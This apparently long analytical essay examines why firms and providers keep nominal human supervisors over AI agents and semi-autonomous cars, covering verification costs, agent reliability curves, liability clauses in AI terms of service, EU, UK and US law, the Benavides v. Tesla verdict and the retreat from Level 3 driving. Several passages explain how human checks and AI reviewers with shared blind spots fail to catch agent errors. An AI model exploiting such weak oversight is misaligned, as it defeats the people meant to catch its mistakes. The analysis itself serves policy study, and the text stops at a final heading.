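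A firm automates a task if automating it costs less than the human wage, and it can afford to verify the result if verifying costs less than its budget for checking. These two thresholds divide work into four zones. The examples in the last column are only illustrations.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | A short piece of code with a visible result |
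| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | A large program with a security hole that its tests don't cover |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Choosing which young company to fund |

More computing power moves tasks into the first two zones, but it doesn't give people more hours to check. Catalini and colleagues expect growth in the Runaway Risk Zone and a shortage of future checkers as AI takes over junior work. They point out that the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for short pieces of code, whose output a person can judge in seconds.

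According to the model, firms will use agents in the Runaway Risk Zone because they pay for checking but bear only part of the damage from not checking. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of jobs, a failure costs $10,000 in total, and a $40 check catches 80% of failures. The check prevents an expected loss of $80, so it is worth doing. But if the firm bears only a fifth of the loss, and customers or strangers bear the rest, the check saves the firm $16 and skipping it is more profitable.

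In the model, the firm chooses a checking budget that minimises its spending on checks plus the expected cost of unverified failures. The budget rises with the firm's liability and the number of agents it runs, and falls as the agents become better aligned with what people want. The last result agrees with the chaining model. Catalini and colleagues add that as the volume of work grows, even firms that employ experts will have to check only samples.

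The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how many tasks are in each zone. Its formula for the cost to verify is also odd. A consultant may need two hours to review a corporate strategy whose results take five years to appear, but the formula multiplies the wage by something closer to the five years. The authors defend this on the grounds that the checker remains responsible for the whole period. The cost to verify is therefore partly a cost of liability, and it would fall sharply for a supervisor who signs off without expecting to be blamed. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on the formula, since it requires only that a check cost the firm more than it saves.

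### The cost of doing without a supervisor

If checking is so expensive, a firm might prefer an agent that doesn't need it. Such an agent is hard to build because small error rates compound, as they do in Kremer's model. If errors are independent, an agent can make no more than about one error in 5,000 steps if it is to complete 99% of fifty-step jobs without a mistake. For 500-step jobs, the limit is about one in 50,000.

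Proving that an agent is this reliable also takes extensive testing. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 5,000, a company needs about 15,000 independent steps in a row without an error. Proving that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as much testing, and somebody has to verify the tests.

The organisation METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time, with length measured as the time a human would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's results well. An agent's success rate would then have a half-life, so an agent that completed half of ten-hour tasks would complete a quarter of twenty-hour ones.

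Ord has since changed position. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepts a reanalysis of the same data in which the risk of failure falls during a task. The newer curve has a shape parameter k, which is 1 if the risk is constant and lower if it declines. It was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and it had changed little as models improved. The chance of success after time T, for an agent with a 50% horizon of H, is

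0.5^((T/H)ᵏ)

With k at 0.6, an agent with a ten-hour horizon completes about 35% of twenty-hour tasks, compared with 25% on the constant-risk curve. It does worse on short tasks. On the constant-risk curve, it can complete 99% of tasks lasting about nine minutes, but the newer curve puts that limit at about half a minute. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the newer one and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task can be if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

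On any of these curves, an agent that is impressive at ten-hour jobs is far from reliable enough to do them unsupervised. Raising its 99% horizon to ten hours would take about six doublings if the risk is constant and about ten if k is 0.6. METR's horizons have been doubling every few months, so at that rate this would take a few years. Until then, a firm that uses agents for such jobs has to either have someone catch the failures or accept them.

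If the risk of failure declines as a task goes on, that also affects when a person should check the agent's work. If agents fail early because they misread the task, checking the plan after a few steps may be more useful than checking the result at the end. But the risk could also decline because agents quickly fail the tasks they can't do, leaving the ones they were always likely to finish. In that case, an early check would mostly identify tasks that a person should have done.

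According to Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), a firm can make an agent more reliable by paying for it to work longer, but only up to a point. The paper analyses a METR chart of performance against spending, in which each model's time horizon eventually levelled off as spending rose. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human-equivalent work on 45-minute tasks and about $120, roughly a human engineer's rate, on two-hour tasks. These models are now well out of date, and Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. The method may also overstate hourly costs, because it divides a budget large enough for the longest tasks by a shorter time horizon. Researchers dispute whether hourly costs rise from one generation of models to the next. The levelling off within each model is easier to see, and it means that fixing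 the last failures may require a better model.

### Tests, proofs and AI reviewers

An obvious objection is that software can do the checking instead of people. The programmer who moves billing code to a new library can run a thousand tests in a minute. A proof checker can confirm a long mathematical argument that few people could follow. Catalini and colleagues accept this. They call it easy verification when checking a result takes much less effort than understanding how the AI produced it, and their examples include protein folding and mathematical proofs. If most work were like that, careful checking would take little effort and premise 2 would fail.

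Automated tests reduce the human's work, but they often leave the hard part. A proof checker establishes that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to make sure it is the right theorem. Tests for billing code can show that every invoice adds up even when the code rounds tax differently from what the company's contract requires. Catalini and colleagues count a check as part of doing the work once a machine can measure it, and define human verification as whatever remains. This makes the claim that verification stays expensive partly true by definition, although the amount left for humans may become very small.

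AI reviewers might handle the rest, since a second AI model can also read the contract. In the paper's model, AI review makes the measured cost of verification fall with the cost of computing. But the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. If both misread the contract in the same way, the reviewer will approve the mistake, and the firm will be more confident in a wrong result.

Suppose an agent gets 5% of jobs wrong, and an AI reviewer misses a tenth of the faults, whatever their cause. The reviewer reduces faulty work to 0.5% of jobs, and a second, independent reviewer reduces it to 0.05%. But if two-fifths of the faults come from misunderstandings that all the models share, no reviewer catches those faults. One reviewer then leaves 2.3% of jobs faulty, two leave 2.03%, and adding more can't bring the rate below 2%.

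Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty for shared errors and don't measure it. The overlap in errors could be small, especially if the reviewer is a different kind of model, has different information or can run the code. An AI reviewer with some blind spots may also be much better than a tired human who approves everything. The reply shows that a firm can't reliably estimate how many errors similar models will all miss by multiplying their miss rates, but it doesn't show that people would catch more.

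### When thin checking is cheapest

How much checking is worth doing depends on how often the agent fails and how much a failure harms whoever decides on the checks. To see how these interact in the three-step job, suppose a three-second glance at the result catches 2% of faulty jobs, a ten-minute check at the end catches half, and ten-minute checks after every step catch 80% of the faults at each step. These catch rates are invented. The table shows which choice gives the smallest total loss for different losses from a missed fault, measured in hours of the checker's time.

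| Success rate per step | No check | Three-second glance | One check at the end | Check every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Below 0.3 hours | 0.3 to 2.8 hours | 2.8 to 7.4 hours | Above 7.4 hours |
| 99% | Below 1.4 hours | 1.4 to 12 hours | 12 to 37 hours | Above 37 hours |
| 99.9% | Below 14 hours | 14 to 116 hours | 116 to 370 hours | Above 370 hours |

Suppose a fault takes ten hours to fix. If an agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time, the firm should check every step. At 99%, a glance is enough, and at 99.9%, the firm should not check at all. The cheapest amount of supervision falls because the agent has improved, not because anyone is lazy or breaks a rule.

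Thin checking is therefore better for a firm than careful checking when the agent is already good and a missed fault would do the firm little harm. It is better than no supervision when faults still cost the firm more than brief checks do. A firm that could lose a year's revenue through an agent's mistake should keep checking carefully even if the agent is 99.9% reliable, but it may switch to brief checks if someone else bears most of the loss.

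On these costs alone, customers would stop glancing at the agent's work once it was reliable enough. But the shorter the check, the less a provider gains by making its agent that reliable. At a wage of $60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $10, so if a provider could make checks unnecessary by spending $10 million, its customers would save that amount after a million jobs. If those customers have already switched to a three-second glance, which costs 5 cents, saving $10 million takes 200 million jobs. A provider with a huge market may still find that worthwhile, but in a specialised trade with a few thousand jobs a year, customers could keep glancing for a long time.

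## Who answers for failures

Laws and contracts decide who bears the loss when an agent fails. Premise 3, that responsibility moves to the provider only when the supervisor is removed, fits some driving laws well but AI agents less well, because their providers' contracts make the user responsible whether or not anyone is watching.

### The threshold in driving law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets an unusually precise threshold for liability. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car that needs a driver to keep watch is therefore not legally self-driving, however well it drives.

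Once the government authorises a car as self-driving, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors can't charge that person for how the car drives while the system is engaged. Instead, a company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator. The user-in-charge must take over if the system gives enough warning, and is then liable as a driver again. The immunity covers only driving offences. For injuries, a 2018 law requires the self-driving car's insurer to pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

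Suppose a car runs a red light while its software is steering. If the car is at Level 2, the driver has committed an offence, but if it is an authorised self-driving car, the driver has immunity and the company may face sanctions. The software could be the same in both cases, so a manufacturer that never applies for authorisation leaves the driver answerable for the offence.

The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can safely drive itself unmonitored. A carmaker that stays below the threshold therefore can't advertise as if it were above it, which is a problem for any business that depends on supervised autonomy feeling like full autonomy. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, and the government's target for full implementation was the second half of 2027.

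### The terms that users accept

No comparable statute covers software agents, so the nearest counterpart to the threshold is in the provider's terms of service. OpenAI sells personal agents called dots, which can communicate and buy things for their users. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users are responsible for what dots do on their behalf and must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing what the agent does and writes. If a dot buys the wrong thing, the user has to notice the mistake and contact the bank or payment company.

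Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions", such as operating software, and tell users not to rely on them without "independently confirming their accuracy". As far as the law allows, Anthropic limits its total liability to the last six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 if an agent destroyed $10,000 worth of work. Microsoft (2025) makes users of its Copilot assistant "solely responsible" for actions they request and any consequences. The same list of warnings describes Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", although it can carry out tasks for users.

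These clauses are typical. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools and found that providers consistently give users rights in the output along with responsibility for whether it is correct and legal. Some also require users to cover the provider's losses if someone else sues. Loyal Agents (2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that all four put the risk on the user, with no material difference for paying subscribers. Within days of Meta buying Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Moltbook's terms made users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do (AI News, *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*).

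None of these contracts sets a level of autonomy above which responsibility shifts to the provider. Under Anthropic's terms, a subscriber who lets Claude Code run in auto mode is as responsible as one who reads every command. Treude describes this as treating delegation as mere use, and considers it coherent for a closely supervised assistant but increasingly strained as agents act alone.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) would make the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the scope the user authorised and for unsafe automation under the provider's control. The account holder would be responsible for things like fraudulent instructions and "knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations". A programmer who approves the fiftieth request by reflex has arguably not knowingly overridden anything, so the provider would bear some of the loss that today's terms put on the programmer.

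Contracts, however, bind only the people who agree to them. If the programmer's agent breaks the billing code and a thousand customers pay too much, Anthropic's liability cap doesn't apply to those customers, because they never accepted its terms. The provider could try to make the programmer reimburse it for the customers' claims, but the programmer can't pay more than they own. A provider that wants protection from outsiders' claims therefore needs the law to hold someone else liable.

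### The person who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this problem its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where control-room operators got much of the blame even though their instruments had misled them about a stuck valve.

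Approval prompts may make it easier to blame users of AI agents by providing excellent evidence against them, even if the prompts stop very few errors. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that in UK law a negligence claim requires foreseeable harm. An agent may make hundreds of decisions after one instruction, and its user can't foresee them all. But a programmer who has approved a three-line command can hardly argue that the harm it caused was unforeseeable, because the prompt displayed the command.

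Critics have made a similar argument about Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Organisations that deploy the system must assign oversight to competent staff with enough authority. The person assigned might become what JOLT Digest calls a "liability sponge".

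A regulator can see that a company appointed somebody and trained them, but can't easily see whether that person would notice a wrong output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) calls such procedures a poor proxy for the capability that Article 14 requires. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but his point seems right. After a failure, the records will show that a trained person had the power to stop the system and didn't. Blame will then fall on that person or their employer, even if nobody could have done the job well. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broader objection that the EU is relying on oversight without evidence that it works.

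Article 14 requires the provider, not the overseer, to design a system that people can oversee effectively, so the provider is in breach if nobody could. The Act's fines also apply to companies and other organisations in the supply chain, not to the employee overseeing the system. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds that the Act divides responsibility awkwardly. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where the provider doesn't control staffing or time pressure. The provider and deployer can plausibly blame each other, and both can blame the overseer.

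Nobody can test the prediction yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for most stand-alone high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit checks, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. Even then, Article 14 will not cover many agents, including the one used by the programmer with fifty prompts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a survey, classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk but finds that an ordinary coding agent mainly faces rules on transparency and cybersecurity.

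Some philosophers think the user should answer for an agent regardless of fault. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, so the person in charge should set its rules and limits beforehand and inspect the results afterwards. Because this person had an earlier chance to take precautions, they owe others an account of what went wrong even if they did nothing blameworthy. This is a claim about moral answerability, which needn't include paying damages. It is also most convincing when the user could shape the agent's behaviour, and a subscriber who can only click "allow" or "deny" has little opportunity to do that.

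### An illustration: a switch that doesn't happen

*When Engineering Meets Economics*, by Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, sets out an economic framework in which a traffic regulator wants to minimise the total cost of precautions and crashes, while a carmaker minimises the costs it bears itself. An example with invented numbers shows how much these aims can differ for an AI agent.

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of error on each task and an error costs $10,000, so the expected loss is $10 per task. Thin checking costs the user 50 cents and catches 14% of errors, reducing the expected loss to $8.60. The provider bears 10% of that loss, the user 30%, and third parties 60%.

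The provider could also make the agent reliable enough to work without a supervisor. That would cost $2 per task and reduce the expected loss to $2, but the provider would bear all of that loss because there would be no supervisor to blame.

| Who pays | Thin checking | No supervisor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | $0.86 | $4.00 | +$3.14 |
| User | $3.08 | $0 | −$3.08 |
| Third parties | $5.16 | $0 | −$5.16 |
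| Total | $9.10 | $4.00 | −$5.10 |

The provider would need to raise its price by $3.14 to break even on the switch, but the user would save only $3.08 and won't pay that much more. The switch therefore doesn't happen, even though it would cut the total cost by more than half. Third parties would be willing to pay the missing six cents, but they don't know that an error will affect them until it does. If the provider bore 50% of the loss under thin checking, its cost would be $4.30, and switching would save it 30 cents even without a price increase.

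A gap of six cents is obviously fragile, so it matters which assumptions produce it.

The share of the loss that falls on outsiders matters most. If users will pay for whatever they save, the provider and the user together compare $3.94 with $4. Moving losses from outsiders to either of them changes their combined total, but moving losses between the two doesn't, because the price can adjust. The switch would happen if outsiders bore 59% of the loss instead of 60%.

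The result also depends on a sharp threshold. If the provider's share stayed at 10% after the supervisor left and the user's stayed at 30%, the switch would cost the provider an additional $1.34 and save the user $2.48, so they could easily agree on a price. A sliding scale like the one interface proposes would also make the switch easier.

Users must also be willing to pay for relief. If they would pay nothing extra, as a strong version of premise 4 implies, the provider switches only when it bears more than about 47% of the loss under thin checking.

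The result is less sensitive to the cost of reliability than it looks. If reliability cost less than $1.94 per task, the provider and user would switch on their own, and if it cost more than $7.10, thin checking would be cheaper for everyone taken together. Across the wide range between those figures, private incentives keep a supervisor even though replacing them would be cheaper overall. That range doesn't depend on the six cents.

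The user has no reason to restore real oversight either. If a careful check cost $5 and caught 80% of errors, the total cost would fall from $9.10 to $7. But the user's own cost would rise from $3.08 to $5.60, and most of the benefit would go to strangers.

### Does a nominal supervisor protect the company?

The example assumes that the provider bears only a tenth of the loss while a human is formally in charge. *Benavides v. Tesla* tests that assumption for cars. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

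McGee was a supervisor in name only. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so he was responsible for watching the road, but he wasn't doing so. Tesla also argued that he had overridden the car's cruise control by keeping his foot on the accelerator.

In August 2025 a Miami jury nevertheless found Tesla partly responsible. Juries don't publish their reasons, but this one accepted that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla hadn't warned drivers adequately. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. They could also draw on the company's advertising. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that the judge's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video in which the person in the driver's seat is "only there for legal reasons", which is the arrangement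 the freeze claim describes.

The jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's part of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to Ifeng Technology's report on the appeal (2026). Tesla therefore owed roughly three-quarters of all the money despite bearing only a third of the fault. In the illustration, a provider share of 33% would be more than enough to cause the switch if users still bore 30%.

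The *Benavides* verdict was the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants. The verdict supports Robertson's argument that product liability law can already divide responsibility while a driver is formally in charge. But it doesn't show what the average crash costs a carmaker, because many claims settle or never reach a lawyer.

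Tesla may still pay less. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, but Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July to throw out the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the court applied that cap to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the company would still owe about $172 million.

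The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition of business groups also filed briefs for Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), describes the coalition as opposing any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". A ruling that no such duty exists could matter more than the size of the award, because those features might include better driver monitoring, one of the few things that could make a nominal supervisor pay attention. The Chamber listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and there are no reports of a decision since.

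Lawmakers can also restore the protection. Ifeng Technology describes a Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to the programmer and the programmer's employer as well as the provider. Defendants can still argue that somebody else was at fault, among other defences, so a provider can still blame the person who approved the agent's request. If anything, a nominal supervisor is slightly more useful to the provider now that it can't blame the agent.

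### Europe's answers

In *AI Liability in Europe*, Botero Arcila (2023) asks who should compensate a person harmed by software: its developer, the company that bought it or the human resources professional who was "supervising" it. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions.

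EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on people. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that an agency's automated production of a credit score was itself such a decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the rules wouldn't cover the agency and the bank couldn't explain how the agency had produced the score. The restrictions can therefore apply to an automated step even when a person formally makes the final decision.

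The ruling counts directly against rubber-stamping, but only in decisions about individuals, such as whether they get a loan. It doesn't cover the deletion of a database or a mistaken purchase. It also leaves open how much thought a human must give to a score before the decision stops depending on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article that the court had applied, so companies may get more room for automated decisions.

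The new Product Liability Directive goes further by treating software as a product and making manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Bauer notes that it also gives claimants access to evidence and lets courts presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

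Two of its provisions affect nominal supervisors. Under the first, a manufacturer's liability to a victim doesn't shrink because a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. If a defective home-care agent injures a patient and a careless nurse failed to stop it, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer. A court may reduce the payment if the victim was careless, so the manufacturer may still pay less when a careless supervisor is the one injured. The second provision prevents manufacturers from limiting this liability by contract, so a $100 cap in the terms of service wouldn't limit such a claim.

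However, the directive does little about the typical failures of office software. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. Wachter's *Loopholes in EU AI Regulation* criticises the EU's liability rules for focusing on material harm and ignoring financial losses from faulty AI. If an agent sends €10,000 to the wrong supplier, the company that loses the money can't use the directive to recover it. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in February 2025, and Bauer finds no successor under discussion.

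American law has a similar gap. Under the economic loss rule, which varies by state, a plaintiff generally can't use product liability law to recover a purely financial loss and has to rely on a contract instead. When an agent writes the billing code, that contract is the one with the $100 cap, and the overcharged customers' most obvious claim is against the company that billed them.

Premise 3 is therefore weakest where agents are most common. A carmaker that removes the driver takes on claims for deaths and injuries that it could previously share. But a provider of coding agents has so little liability for financial losses that removing the supervisor may add almost none. Liability gives such a provider hardly any reason to keep the user supervising the agent, though it does give the provider a reason to keep the user contractually responsible.

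## What happened in the driver-assistance market

Premise 4 is that buyers will pay to be relieved of the work but will pay little extra to be relieved of the responsibility. Cars are the best market test so far, because BMW and Mercedes-Benz sold both Level 2 systems, which steered while the driver watched the road, and Level 3 systems, which let the driver read a book. Few people bought Level 3, and both companies have dropped it from the 2026 versions of their flagship saloons. These results fit the premise but are hard to interpret, because the Level 3 systems worked in so few situations.

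### What Level 3 buyers got

Mercedes launched Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, as an option on the S-Class and later the electric EQS. The first version could drive at up to 60 km/h, according to DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*, so it was mostly useful in motorway traffic jams. An update then raised the limit to 95 km/h, but at the higher speed the car had to stay in the right-hand lane and follow another vehicle (*Mercedes-Benz: Highly automated up to 95 km/h on the highway*). Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) gives a starting price of €5,950 and says drivers could legally watch television, read a newspaper or work while the car drove.

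The American version was more limited and more expensive. It worked at up to 40 mph on certain highways in California and Nevada, and owners paid $2,500 a year for it on top of the price of the hardware, according to Dnistran in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Hawkins (2026) adds in *Mercedes temporarily scraps its Level 3 ‘eyes-off’ driving feature* that the car needed another vehicle in front of it, readable lane markings and a freeway that Mercedes had mapped. The system didn't work at night or in the rain, and the driver had to leave the headlights and wipers on automatic.

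BMW's Personal Pilot L3 reached the 7 Series in March 2024. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, it cost €6,000, was sold only in Germany and worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with separated carriageways. It could drive in the dark, which BMW presented as a first. But it didn't work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C, according to BMWBlog (2026).

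In February 2025, the carmaker Stellantis (2025) described a Level 3 system called STLA AutoDrive as "ready for deployment", at up to 60 km/h, including at night and in bad weather. Six months later, three people familiar with the programme told Reuters that the company had shelved it because of high costs, technical problems and doubts about demand. BNN Bloomberg's *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025) carries the report, along with the company's reply that the technology was available but that there was "limited market demand". Because AutoDrive never went on sale, the decision to shelve it is evidence of the demand Stellantis expected rather than of what customers actually bought.

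### What replaced it

With BMW's new Motorway Assistant, a Level 2 system, the driver can let go of the wheel at up to 130 km/h but must keep watching the road. The car can change lanes by itself once the driver confirms with a glance, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). BMW sells the system on the iX3, an electric SUV, in a €1,450 package with a City Assistant that stops at red lights and sets off again. heise's *Autonomous Driving* gives a similar expected price for the 7 Series.

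Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it calls Level 2++. The new system can drive from door to door through city traffic, but Dnistran reports that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Stellantis has also turned to Level 2++, and two of its brands have introduced prototypes (Carscoops, *Fiat And Maserati Introduce Level 2++ Hands-Free Driving Prototypes*, 2026). According to Tessier's *Stellantis et Wayve* (2026), the company's chief executive believes that a partnership with Wayve, a self-driving software company, can make such systems cheaper and quicker to develop.

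| System | Level | Where it drives | Top speed | Driver may look away | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | 3 | Motorways, under set conditions | 95 km/h | Yes | From €5,950 |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, US | 3 | Mapped freeways in two states, by day, in clear weather | 64 km/h | Yes | $2,500 a year |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 3 | German motorways, with no rain or roadworks | 60 km/h | Yes | €6,000 |
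| BMW Motorway & City Assistant | 2 | Motorways, with some help in cities | 130 km/h | No | €1,450 |

A BMW buyer who wanted to look away from the road therefore paid about four times as much for a system with less than half the maximum operating speed.

### Two UN regulations

Carmakers in Europe and many countries elsewhere get these systems approved under United Nations regulations. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It now allows speeds of up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes, but each country must write it into national law before anybody can use such a system on its roads. S&P Global Mobility names Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that have.

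Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, including those that allow hands-free motorway driving and initiate lane changes. Because the driver remains responsible, countries have much less to change in their own laws. BMW's approval under this regulation lets it offer its Level 2 Motorway Assistant in 60 countries, whereas it sold Personal Pilot L3 in one. Even if both systems cost the same to develop, BMW could spread the cost of the Level 2 system over a far larger market.

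Regulation 171 also requires the car to monitor the driver constantly. In the iX3, a camera watches the driver's face, and BMWBlog reports that the car won't set off from a traffic light if the driver isn't paying attention. So the rule that makes supervised autonomy easy to sell also discourages drivers from supervising in name only, though how much depends on how well the cameras work.

The United States has a similar imbalance, though the UN rules don't apply there. Carmakers could sell hands-free systems because no law formally prohibited them, while Mercedes had to get Drive Pilot certified state by state.

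### Why Level 3 failed

S&P Global Mobility attributes the difference between the two markets to liability, but BMW and Mercedes gave other reasons. BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said that demand was "not at a stage where we could be profitable". Mercedes cited middling demand and high production costs, according to Hawkins, and its spokesman Tobias Mueller said the system didn't offer customers much benefit.

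Companies may prefer not to discuss their legal exposure, so their silence on it proves little. Their behaviour is better evidence, and it suggests that liability doesn't stop a carmaker that expects to make enough money. Mercedes accepted some liability for Drive Pilot for about four years, and both it and Stellantis are now working on Level 4 robotaxis, which would leave them or their partners with more liability. WardsAuto reports that a prototype S-Class robotaxi has begun trials on public roads in Abu Dhabi.

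Liability probably did harm indirectly. A company that will have to pay for crashes has good reason to allow its system only on easy roads, at low speeds and in dry weather. It will also add backup parts and test for longer. Much of the high cost or narrow usefulness could therefore result from liability, which makes these explanations hard to separate.

The hardware was expensive. Drive Pilot used more than 35 sensors, including lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and Mercedes installed duplicate steering, braking and electrical systems in case one set failed. Carscoops lists further costs for BMW's system, such as powerful computers, extra validation, safety certification and continuous fleet monitoring. Mercedes also had to end its contract with its lidar supplier, Luminar, which had failed to meet Mercedes's requirements and later filed for bankruptcy.

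Sensors may matter less in the next generation. According to WardsAuto, the Level 2++ system in the new S-Class already includes a lidar, and the step to Level 3 will mainly require backup steering, braking and power. If so, drivers of supervised cars will already have paid for much of the equipment they need to stop supervising. Dnistran lists cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors for MB.Drive Assist Pro but no lidar, so this may not apply to every model.

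Slow regulation explains where the companies could sell Level 3, but not why it performed so poorly in Germany. By December 2024, German law allowed Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h. Mercedes's Drive Pilot had just reached 95 km/h, and the company hoped to reach the legal limit by the end of the decade. BMW's system stayed at 60 km/h until BMW dropped it. At least in their home market, the companies' own technology or caution, rather than the legal speed limit, held them back.

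Narrow usefulness best explains the weak demand. When Germany approved Drive Pilot, an S-Class cost at least €126,830, according to DW, so the option added less than 5% to the price. Buyers could presumably afford to pay for relief from responsibility if they wanted it, but Drive Pilot offered little of it.

Suppose a commuter near Munich spends half an hour a week in slow motorway traffic in suitable weather. That is 130 hours over five years, so a €6,000 option costs about €46 for each hour of reading. If the system worked for an hour on each of 220 working days a year, it would cost about €5.50 an hour. A €1,450 Level 2 system that worked for the same hours would cost about €1.30 an hour, so the freedom to look away would add about €4. Many buyers of luxury cars would probably pay €4 for an hour of undisturbed work, but far fewer would pay €46.

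Level 3 also relieved drivers only partly, because a driver who may have to take over can't sleep or sit in the back. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW managed the problem of handing control back to the driver but didn't solve it, and that a narrow range of uses and a €6,000 price kept the system a novelty. Many companies working on full autonomy, including Waymo, have said they consider Level 3 too dangerous because of this handover.

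The German sales record is therefore weak evidence for premise 4. Buyers turned down an expensive product that they could rarely use and that still required them to be ready to take over. Nobody has yet offered them freedom from responsibility on all the roads and at all the speeds where a good Level 2 system works, so their refusal doesn't show how much they would pay for it.

### The forecasts

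S&P Global Mobility, which forecasts that Level 3 will remain a niche, sells forecasts to carmakers, and its article ends by inviting readers to get in touch about buying more. This gives the company a reason to sound certain, but no obvious reason to favour one level over the other.

S&P Global's forecast may deserve less weight because the company's outlook changed substantially within a year and could change again before 2030. In March 2025, S&P Global (2025) expected Stellantis to launch AutoDrive first in the US, probably in California and Texas, and then in the EU. It also expected the Chinese carmaker Li Auto's Level 3 system to be ready for public release later that year. Stellantis had shelved AutoDrive by August, and by March 2026 S&P Global was describing early Level 3 systems as commercially unsustainable.

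### Tesla sells the feeling

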